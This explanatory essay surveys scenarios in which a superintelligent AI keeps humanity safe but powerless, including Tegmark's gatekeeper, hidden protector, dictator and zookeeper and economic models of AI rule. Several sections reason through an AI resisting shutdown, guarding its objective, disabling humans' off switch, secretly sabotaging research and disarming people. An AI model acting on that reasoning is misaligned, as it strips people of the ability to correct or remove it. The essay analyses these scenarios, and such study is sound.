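# Humans Kept Safe but Powerless Under a Superintelligent AI

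## What it means for humans to be kept safe but powerless

A custodial outcome is a possible future in which an artificial intelligence protects humans who cannot overrule or remove it. These people might live long, comfortable lives. They would choose their meals, their friends and perhaps their work, but they would have no say over the system that made this possible or the direction of their civilisation. The idea is part of a wider debate about the effects of building a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of the ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, that many such scenarios rest on capabilities no system has yet shown. The debate therefore relies mostly on reasoning about what a machine that powerful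 would do with people, depending on its aims.

### An old idea

On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius" and now collected in *Canterbury Pieces*. Its author was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants and animals, and argued that humans were building their own successors as masters of the earth. He predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off tame than in their present wild state.

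Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation, just as farmers on the whole treat their animals well because they need them. He recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that machinery was already making machinery. His letter ends by calling for war to the death against every machine. He added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that human servitude had already begun.

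Butler did not settle on one view. In 1865 he wrote in the same newspaper that it was a mistake to think of machines as rivals, since they were extra limbs of the human body. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he returned to the comparison with the horse and the dog, and to the people who were unconcerned, thinking they would probably be better off, but this time the passage calls this "so dishonourable a future".

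A superintelligence that could design and run its own factories would not need human mechanics, so people's survival would depend mostly on its goals.

### Objectives, and why so many of them favour power

An AI's objective is whatever its behaviour works towards. Programmers may write it down, or it may form during training, which can produce objectives they didn't intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that developers rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and that learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The alignment problem is the problem of preventing such failures in systems that matter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes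 it as ensuring that artificial agents want what we want them to want. "Want" is shorthand here and doesn't imply feelings.

Greater intelligence does not solve the problem by itself. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligence could aim at human comfort and give no weight to human self-government, just as it could aim at making paperclips.

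Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals call for many of the same means. Tarsney borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Similarly, an AI whose objective is to keep every human alive and well would have reason to stay on, because it can't protect anyone once engineers switch it off. It would also have reason to keep its objective unaltered, since a replacement might leave humans out, and to acquire energy, computers, sensors and influence over governments, which would make protecting people easier. An AI built to make paperclips would have reason to seek the same things.

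Tarsney puts the point into mathematics. Picture an agent at a fork in a decision tree. Each branch t opens up a set of "lotteries", L(t), which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could reach by some strategy from there on. If u measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goals, the branch is worth as much as its best lottery:

u(t) = max u(l), over all lotteries l in L(t).

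If one branch contains every lottery that the other contains and some more, its best lottery is at least as good as the other's, whatever u is. An AI that nobody can switch off can still switch itself off, so by this reasoning it loses nothing by being secure and may gain. More often, each branch offers something the other lacks, and the choice depends on the agent's particular goals. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. He also argues that the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, as custodial outcomes presuppose.

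In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and finds only biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving its existing desires. These biases are milder than a drive for power, but a guardian with both would have some reason to dislike unpredictable humans who could rewrite it.

Thorstad objects that power's usefulness does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also tried one of Russell's examples on GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. In the example, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living human tumours in order to run the trials.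 GPT-4o declined to do so and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can produce the moral objection, but not how a far more capable system would act with real power.

The objection counts more against extinction than against custody. Thorstad's would-be robber holds back out of concern for others. A custodial AI has plenty of that concern, but it gives too little weight to people running their own affairs. Thorstad's term "catastrophic underweighting" covers this, since it describes agents that treat some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it is. He could reply that a model able to see what is wrong with the tumours can also see what is wrong with taking charge of everyone. That may be true, but the wrongness of taking charge is harder to learn, because humans disagree about when it is wrong.

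*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens could vote out their rulers, so a singleton does not by itself leave people powerless. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, and people might barely notice it if it enforced only a few background conditions while daily life went on as usual. Bostrom worries that a bad singleton would remove the ordinary remedies for bad government. When a country is badly run, people leave, neighbours invade or do visibly better, and eventually something changes. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and he thinks it might be stable forever.

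### Three tests

A future counts as custodial, in the sense used here, if it passes three tests:

1. People's basic welfare is secure.
2. People cannot overrule or remove the AI.
3. The AI intends to keep people in being, meaning that their survival is part of what its behaviour works towards.

Russell's cancer trials show why the definition must include welfare. The humans in that story are at the AI's mercy, and it has good reason to keep them alive as long as it needs patients, but no one would call them safe. The welfare test also excludes an AI that preserves people in order to torment them, which would pass the other two tests. "Basic" welfare means food, shelter, health and physical safety. The definition leaves open whether a life with those things and no power is a good one.

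Many powerful guardians can be removed, so the people they protect are not powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Similarly, a country might let a superintelligence run its hospitals, power grid and budget, but vote every few years on whether to continue, and keep trained people and spare systems that could take over. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about delegation in general, which they say is not disempowerment while people retain real decision rights and a way to replace the system. But people must be able to remove the AI in practice, and a constitutional right to dismiss it means little if the AI can talk most voters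 out of ever using it.

Being kept safe implies that someone intends to protect you. Suppose a superintelligence pursues projects elsewhere in the solar system and ignores the Earth. People on Earth farm, marry and hold elections, but they could not stop it if it one day wanted the planet's iron. They are powerless and safe for the moment, but nobody is looking after them.

People in a future that passes all three have not lost all control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. The paper stresses that control comes in levels, so losing it at one level need not mean losing it at another. Someone in a custodial future might set and reach goals in her garden or laboratory while having no influence over the rules that govern what she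 does there. Chin and colleagues allow that humanity could stay in control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. But on their account, an entity in control must also be able to reset its goals, and people in a custodial future could not do so if they later wanted to manage without the guardian.

Bales separates three forms of disempowerment. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation means that they lose the ability to build decent daily lives, including finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Domination means that the AI has illegitimate power over them, and on one reading this counts as domination even if the AI never uses that power. Humans kept safe but powerless are disenfranchised but largely spared incapacitation. Whether they are dominated depends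 on what makes power legitimate. Bales leaves that question mostly open, along with whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable. He also thinks that the most radical forms would require an extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting one is speculative.

### Neighbouring futures

Public warnings mostly concern extinction. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear an escaped superintelligence tend to expect an outcome that humans would not survive. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and describe any future by three quantities: biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and meaningful human agency, which they place on a scale from 0 to 1. In a custodial outcome, survival is assured and civilisation may have more capacity than it has today, but agency is at or near 0.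 An argument that AI could disempower everyone therefore does not show that it would kill anyone, and a plan that prevents extinction may do nothing to prevent custody.

A surveillance state run by humans can also keep its subjects fed, watched and obedient, and AI might make such a state much harder to overthrow. Bales distinguishes this case from AI takeover because some humans still hold power over the rest. Human rulers grow old, quarrel over succession, and have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. The distinction would blur if a dictator left enforcement to an AI that carried on after the dictator's death and nobody could override it. If the AI also took good care of people, the result would be a custodial outcome that a human had started.

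Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they cannot run without people, including soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people's wants and abilities shape most of what the economy produces. If AI systems become cheaper and better workers, officials and artists, people lose some of this influence, even if no AI seizes power. Firms that insist on human staff lose to firms that do not, and the winners use their wealth to influence laws and opinion.

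Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but have less and less influence over economic decisions. This might feel much like custody to the people living through it, but there is no custodian. Many AI systems pursue different goals, and none of them is trying to keep humans alive. Nothing therefore stops a slide into what they call absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. With a single guardian, much depends on getting one objective right, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough. A reply to them, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the premise that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that aligned AI might increase their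 effective control. This argument is most convincing where people can take the decisions back.

Finally, enfeeblement is the loss of human abilities through disuse. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to hand over more and more choices to AI that chooses better, until skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and care for others wither. People can be enfeebled without being powerless, or powerless without being enfeebled, like a skilled engineer in prison. Krook's scenario is still closer to a custodial outcome than Kulveit's, because his AI acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot. People would then have to choose between submitting to the AI and making worse decisions themselves. In this account, the AI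 doesn't need to conquer anyone, because each person gives up decisions for good reasons. The arrangement becomes custodial once too few people could run things without the AI.

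## Five kinds of AI custodian and how they differ

Two AI custodians could both keep everyone fed and safe but leave people with very different lives. One might forbid a single kind of research and ignore everything else, while another might decide how many children people have. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes several such custodians among twelve possible futures, and these scenarios remain the usual starting point for discussing the subject.

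*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) gives a one-line summary of each of twelve scenarios, four of which feature a custodian. These are the gatekeeper, the protector god, the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper, and in each of them a single AI that nobody can challenge lives alongside humans. The fifth custodian, the pet owner, is an older idea and is not among the twelve. In three of the other eight scenarios, no humans are left. AIs wipe people out (conquerors), AIs replace them so gently that people come to see the machines as their children (descendants), or humanity destroys itself before it builds a superintelligence (self-destruction). In three more, people survive and superintelligence never arrives. A human-run surveillance state bans the research (1984), society goes back to medieval farming (reversion), or people abolish property, guarantee everyone an income and have little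 reason to build one (egalitarian utopia). In the last two, humans confine a superintelligence and put it to work (enslaved god), or many superintelligences share the planet with humans and agree to respect everyone's property (libertarian utopia).

### What each custodian does

A gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. The AI would use the least intrusive surveillance it could to watch for attempts to build one. It might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers went ahead anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps with nanotechnology that erased their progress from their memories. It would not try to stop people from causing great suffering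 or even from going extinct.

A pure gatekeeper therefore fails two of the three tests for a custodial future because it does not secure people's welfare and its goal does not include their survival. Human extinction would also prevent people from building rivals, so only the instruction to interfere as little as necessary keeps the gatekeeper from causing it. It still belongs in the comparison because its designers could add a duty to protect people.

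Tegmark's hidden protector, which he calls the protector god, is an AI that maximises human happiness but acts only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in control. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It might also avert an accidental nuclear war by what looked like luck, or plant ideas for useful inventions in people's sleep. It has to let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares this with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who in the film *The Imitation Game* act on only some of their warnings about German submarines so that the enemy won't guess their secret. The hidden protector guarantees people perceived control, the belief that their choices affect what happens, but the AI keeps actual control.

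A benevolent dictator rules openly and enforces strict rules to maximise its own model of human happiness. In Tegmark's version, everybody wears a bracelet that can watch, punish, sedate or kill the wearer, and most people think this is a good thing. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, parties, religion, wilderness, traditional farming and so on, and people can move between them. It forbids harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence everywhere, and sectors add their own rules. In one example, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving for good, which means never seeing their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The AI also limits births and gives every child a basic education, which includes telling them that they may move. Some people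 wish they had more say in shaping their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

Tegmark's descendants scenario is his closest to the pet owner. He imagines a family raising a robot baby and a human baby together, and expects the human child to end up like a puppy in a family that also has a baby, just as cute at first but later kept on a leash. The idea of humans as pets goes back at least to Butler's letter of 1863. Its best-known version is from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said of computers in 1970 that, if we're lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses the remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024) and argues that people should not want to be the pets of even a friendly superintelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was more cheerful, telling a technology forum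 in Austin that robots would be smart enough to realise they need us, and that people want to be "the family pet", according to Residua's *Humans as Robots' Pets* (2015).

None of these remarks defines a pet owner, so the comparison below uses the term for an AI that provides for particular people, decides what they may do, and keeps them because their company serves one of its own goals.

A zookeeper AI keeps humans as a population rather than as companions. Tegmark's version keeps some humans as a curiosity, for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums, and doing so takes very little of its resources. He points out that today's zoos are designed to make humans happy rather than pandas. Humans in the AI's zoo could therefore expect food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. The AI might keep very few of them, since a minimal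 breeding population would be enough.

He also describes a route to the same outcome that is more worrying because it starts from good intentions. Designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI meets this goal by putting them in a large "happiness factory", where it entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other things.

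Tegmark sorts three of these custodians using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety at the bottom to meaning and purpose at the top. The zookeeper focuses on the lowest needs, the dictator aims for education and fun, and the hidden protector puts meaning first. The hierarchy covers what an individual needs for a good life, but it does not include governing a society together. An AI could therefore meet every need in the hierarchy and still make every important decision itself.

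The table compares the five kinds of custodian. Nobody has described the pet owner in as much detail as Tegmark's four, so its column is partly extrapolated from how people keep dogs.

| | Gatekeeper | Hidden protector | Benevolent dictator | Pet owner | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know they are ruled? | Perhaps not, since its sabotage can go unnoticed | No, and many doubt it exists | Yes, and most approve | Yes | Yes, and they sometimes lament it |
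| How good is daily life? | As good or bad as people make it | Better than today, with some avoidable suffering | Luxurious, but often without purpose | Comfortable while the owner stays interested | Safe and healthy, but less fulfilling than it could be |
| Which personal choices remain? | All except work on superintelligence | Nearly all, with secret nudges | Which sector to live in and how to spend the time, but not family size | Small daily ones | Few |
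| Is there collective self-rule? | Yes, on every matter but one | Apparently, but the AI can quietly undo its results | No | No | No |
| May technology advance? | Yes, to just short of superintelligence | Slowly, and always behind the AI's own | Yes, but the AI does the inventing | Only for the owner | Only for the keeper |
| Can anyone leave? | Only the AI's notice, if that | No, and few know there is anything to leave | Sectors yes, the AI's rule no | No | No |

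Comfort and self-rule can vary independently under these custodians. People under a gatekeeper could hold free elections during a famine, while people under a dictator eat well but never vote. Globaia's *How It Could Go* similarly maps 26 human–AI futures by how much control people keep and how much wellbeing results, and most of them involve surrendering control. A single scale for control works less well for the hidden protector, because people living under it would say they had kept nearly all their control.

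### Zoos, pets, children and wards

Like zoo animals, humans under an AI custodian would have far less power than their keeper and would live according to the keeper's purposes. Zookeepers may be fond of a panda, but the panda has no influence over the size of its enclosure. Keepers also decide which animals mate and how many young the zoo can hold. An AI that looked after humans for centuries in a limited space would face the same question, and Tegmark's dictator uses population control.

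Tegmark also retells part of Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which robots run dreary housing projects for Americans whom nobody will employ. The residents are healthy and safe, but contraceptives in the water supply keep them from having children, so most of the population gradually disappears. An AI that treated everyone this way could end humanity while keeping each living person safe.

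The zoo comparison fails in other ways. Zoos answer to inspectors and to a public that can stop buying tickets, but a custodial AI would answer to nobody. Pandas have no concept of governing themselves, whereas people would remember, or could read, that they once did.

The pet comparison adds affection, which a zoo does not require. Butler's letter, reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, observes that we give our animals "whatever experience teaches us to be best for them". Owners decide what is best from their own experience, so the comparison also captures paternalism, the practice of overriding someone's choice for their own good.

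The pet comparison is much weaker as evidence that people would be happy. Dogs like living with humans partly because humans spent thousands of years breeding from the ones that did. Under an AI, people would start out more like wolves. They might settle down anyway. If they didn't, the AI could breed or alter them until they did, but their contentment would then show only that the alteration had worked. The comparison also doesn't fit Wozniak's reason for optimism, because he expected robots to need people, and most owners could manage without their pets. A pet's position depends on its owner staying fond of it, and owners also neuter pets, give them away and have vets put them down.

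Parents, unlike zookeepers, are supposed to set limits for the good of those in their care. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has offered a mother and her baby as a model for how a superintelligence might treat people. But parents expect the child to grow up, and they loosen the rules over time, so a child who can't cross the road alone at three can emigrate at eighteen. Keeping the same rules for fifty years would be very different from raising a child. A superintelligence's lead over people would not shrink as they got older, and it might well grow, so the arrangement would continue unless its designers built in an end. Tegmark's descendants scenario reverses the comparison, with the AIs as gifted children and humanity as the proud parents who die out.

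Legal guardianship is the closest of the four comparisons because the ward is usually an adult, who may have managed her own affairs until a court decided she no longer could. But the court can still demand accounts, narrow the guardian's powers, appoint someone else or restore the ward's rights, and the ward or her relatives can ask it to. Krook's idea of a conservatorship over the whole human race raises the question of who would be the judge. The reason for the guardianship would also differ. A court considers whether the ward can do what ordinary adults do, whereas humanity would be incapable only by comparison with the AI. By that standard, every competent adult would need a guardian once the AI was clever enough.

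### Three hard cases

Suppose a superintelligence blocks weapons of mass destruction and nothing else. It dismantles warheads and stops anyone from engineering a plague, while governments rise and fall as they do now. Human survival is part of its goal if it aims to prevent mass killing. But if it aims only to ensure that no such weapons exist, an Earth without people would meet that goal equally well, and the AI differs from a gatekeeper only in what it forbids.

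The answer also depends on whether people can switch the AI off. If they can, it is an extremely effective arms inspectorate, although a government that wanted the bomb would first target the switch. If they can't, and people otherwise live decently, this future passes all three tests and counts as custodial, but only just. "Powerless" is a poor description of people who still decide nearly everything, but they are vulnerable because only the AI can hold itself to its narrow task.

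Suppose that people govern the Earth exactly as they like, but an AI turns back every ship that tries to leave. If the AI is indifferent to them, this is not custody. But Tegmark notes that the warming Sun will boil away the oceans in about a billion years, and that asteroids will strike long before then. People who cannot get into space cannot move away from the Sun and would struggle to deflect an asteroid, so in the long run they would survive only if the AI chose to save them. If it did, the travel ban would have put them in its custody, even though it never interfered with their laws.

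The easiest case is a superintelligence that people voted into government and can no longer vote out. Even if the referendum was fair and the AI governs well, this future is custodial, because the tests concern what people can do now, not how the AI came to power. Tegmark's dictator also takes over with permission, though from the small team that built it.

The vote may still affect whether the AI's power is legitimate, and therefore whether the AI dominates people in Bales's sense. But the vote counts for less as time passes, because the people who voted die and their grandchildren never had a vote. A time limit in the original referendum would help if people could enforce it. If the AI could decide whether to step down after fifty years, people would spend those years in custody with no guarantee that it would.

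### Attitudes that could lead to custody

Tegmark mostly describes arrangements and gives only brief reasons why a superintelligence would settle on one of them. Van Belle (2026) starts with the reasons in a July preprint, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. He assumes a superintelligence that is sentient (capable of experience), holds moral beliefs and acts on them. He proposes eight principles it might apply to humans and gives a level of confidence for each. He says the levels are subjective and there is no empirical evidence for the list.

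Van Belle has high confidence in six principles. Under "recurprocity", a word he coined, an AI treats lesser beings as it hopes its own successor will treat it. An insurance principle would lead it to preserve other species in case something valuable vanished with them. A precautionary principle would lead it to protect beings whose sentience is in doubt, as British law now does for lobsters and octopuses. A gradualist principle would give less sentient beings fewer rights and resources. Van Belle also expects more sentient minds to draw finer moral distinctions, so they might judge humans one by one. Finally, he expects such minds to differ more from each other, so the worst would be more malicious than we can imagine and the best would be kinder than we can imagine. He has low confidence that morality rises with sentience or that an AI would favour its creators as family.

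These principles could motivate the AIs in Tegmark's scenarios. Insurance suggests a zoo, because it requires only that enough humans survive. Gradualism could make the zoo small. Precaution, like the law that protects lobsters, would protect humans' welfare without requiring that they have a say.

Recurprocity could go further, depending on how the AI hopes its successor will treat it. An AI that hopes its successor will let it run its own affairs has a reason to let people run theirs, but one that just hopes to be kept running needs only to keep people alive. The reasoning also has a gap, because treating humans well does not make a successor kind unless the successor follows the same principle or learns from the example.

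Tegmark's custodians are single machines that mostly apply the same rules to everyone, and they don't need feelings. His gatekeeper has one simple goal. Van Belle allows for many superintelligences with conflicting moral views, ranging from altruism to pure egoism. He also allows for one that treats a generous person differently from a cruel one, so one person might live as a companion and her neighbour as a specimen. Tegmark meant his list to get people talking about which future they want, and he found no consensus among his friends and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* put similar questions to the public. Van Belle's list is less useful for this because the same principle could lead to several ways of life.

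Van Belle and Tegmark both give reasons to doubt the inventor Ray Kurzweil's speculation that AIs will respect humans for having given rise to them. Van Belle doubts that creators can claim special treatment. Tegmark warns against assuming that AIs would feel anything like human gratitude. He adds that even humans show little gratitude to the genes that made them, since we use birth control although our genes built us to reproduce.

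## Why an AI might keep humans alive without giving them a say

An AI with no trace of gratitude might still keep people alive, because doing so would cost it almost nothing.

### The price of a planet

The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. To find Earth's share, divide the area of that disc by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

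A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. Earth has a radius of 6,370 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The AI would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth, provided the gap moved with the planet. If the gap couldn't move, the AI would have to leave a whole ring open and would lose about one part in 23,500, which is nearly 100,000 times more but still a small share.

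An AI that gave human welfare even a slight weight could therefore spare the resources to keep people alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, bases a forecast on this. It suggests that this slight concern could come from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly work. Most people wouldn't want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk, and an AI might end up with a similar attitude to us.

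According to the post, these people would probably also live well. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of how people use them, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them. Planning good lives for them would take few resources beyond those needed to keep them alive.

### Why a say costs more

The post estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If an AI gave human interests a weight of one millionth and divided the galaxies accordingly, people would get 4,000 of them. That would be enormous wealth, but the AI would still control 99.9999% of the total. The post expects humanity to get only a tiny share. A given amount of matter can support only a limited amount of computation, so people confined to a small share could never grow into minds that matched the AIs in charge.

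An AI might have to give up far more to share authority with humans than to share resources. If people kept a working off switch and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever using it, an AI that saw the switch purely as a risk would expect to lose a thousandth of everything it hoped to achieve. That is over two million times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it cared enough about people to accept the smaller loss but not the larger one, it would leave Earth its sunlight and disable the switch. An AI that cared about people governing themselves would also put some value on the switch, but concern for their welfare alone wouldn't give it that reason to keep it.

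One reader objected in a comment on the post that the balance is fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less and would get a real share of power if it valued them a little more. By the figures above, the range between those outcomes is wide, but an AI's concern for people might still fall outside it, and could easily be zero.

Another reader asked whether to expect this outcome by default. The post's author guessed, without using a model, that humanity had perhaps a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of a future badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves about a 77% chance that humans stay alive but are permanently disempowered.

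### Would an AI want to pay?

A reader of the post raised an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $90 is of a $200 billion fortune. The fortune's owner would never miss $90, but that doesn't mean they will give it to you. The small amount matters only if the owner already wants to give you something.

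The post's author accepted this and agreed that the argument fails unless AIs care at least minimally about humanity, so the two sides disagree about whether they will. Several readers pointed out that rich people give to charity and governments spend money on endangered species. Humanity is also a more conspicuous cause than one stranger, and it would be asking to keep what it has. Others replied that humans have let many species die out and have treated indigenous peoples terribly, so an AI that learned from humans might be no better. It might also preserve people in a form they would never have chosen.

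Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue mainly that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. They make these claims in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Resources for Chapter 5* summarises them.

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs would keep us as we keep animals. The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were useful, and others belonged to people who loved them. They think even fewer horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would keep people for pleasure only if it enjoyed them more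 than the puppets it could build from the same matter.

Humans could be pets only if the AI had the right kind of affection for them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes how easily another value could go wrong for them. Suppose an AI loves symmetry and, by its own odd standard, ranks human bodies very highly. It would still have no reason to keep the present population free and happy. It could clone the most symmetrical person, breed even more symmetrical people and store them all in farms using few resources. Similarly, chicken farmers, who mostly wanted eggs and meat, bred birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same problem would arise with an AI that valued truth or beauty, although those words sound nicer. In a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an AI fills galaxies with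 vaguely human-shaped puppets that perform strange dances, with nobody watching.

This reasoning works well against values that only happen to involve people, but less well against a faint concern for particular people and what they want. Breeding replacements would not satisfy that concern, just as someone who loves an old horse wouldn't swap it for a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that caring in the right way is a narrow target, and that AIs probably won't pick up preferences from whatever concepts their training data happens to mention. Another problem is that human writing is full of people who enjoy having power over others, so if training can leave an AI with a little kindness, it might also leave it with a little of that enjoyment.

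People could also lose the planet even if keeping them alive takes few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take much more, but an AI that cared only about keeping people alive could still house them in a small part of the planet and use the rest for something else, as in Tegmark's happiness factory.

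### A ruler that profits from its subjects

An AI with no concern for people might keep them alive for profit. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 argument about dictators to AI. Olson argued that a bandit passing through a village takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because a richer village pays more tax.

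In Thompson's model, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans produce the zinc. The AI gives no weight to human welfare, and people can neither punish it nor escape. In each period it can trade for zinc, take all of it, or tax people and leave them enough to make further work worthwhile. It never trades, since taxing is cheaper. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, s the smaller amount it can seize in each later period from people who have lost their reason to work, and T the gain from a steady tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

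T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

For example, suppose that stealing yields 100 units at once and 10 a year after that, while taxing yields 30 every year. The threshold is then 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to prefer taxing, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat". It might even bind itself to fixed taxes and due process, since people produce more when they trust that they will keep some of it.

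Thompson states that the people in this model have no choices left to make. He says the same logic applies to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, health care and education as long as these raised output. In the model, the AI has no reason to look after anyone who will never work again, such as the very old. People do better in another version, where several equally strong AIs compete and people can move between them. Each AI then takes less to keep people from leaving, but under a singleton people would have no rival AI to move to.

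The result depends on human work being worth something to the AI. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its time would be more valuable on interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to them. The principle shows that both sides can gain by dividing up the work, but not that the workers are worth their upkeep or that the AI couldn't make better use of their land. After cars spread, many horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

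Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to eventually stop being useful to AI. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they note that chess programs paired with human players now do worse than the programs alone. They argue that even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that were more varied than human minds and used less energy.

In Thompson's model, patience gives the AI a reason to protect people while they are useful, but adding machines reverses this by giving a patient AI a reason to invest in doing without them. Suppose the AI can spend 200 units to clear people out and install machines that yield 50 a year, compared with 30 from taxing people. The extra 20 a year is worth 20 / (1 − δ) in total, which exceeds the 200 spent only if δ is above 0.9. An AI with a δ of 0.8 would tax people instead.

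Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them, and that they could pay it to limit accidental harm, such as pollution. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if they have nothing the AI wants. In that case, the AI's self-interest would no longer protect them.

### Before the AI is secure

The low-cost argument assumes an AI that nobody can threaten. While people can still stop the AI, it gives up far more by sparing them. If human governments had one chance in a hundred of shutting it down, leaving them able to try would lose it, in expectation, a hundredth of everything it hoped to achieve. That is about 22 million times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI willing to give up that sunlight once it was safe might not accept the larger loss. It might disarm people without killing them,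 but if killing were quicker or more certain to work, slight concern for their welfare would do little to stop it.

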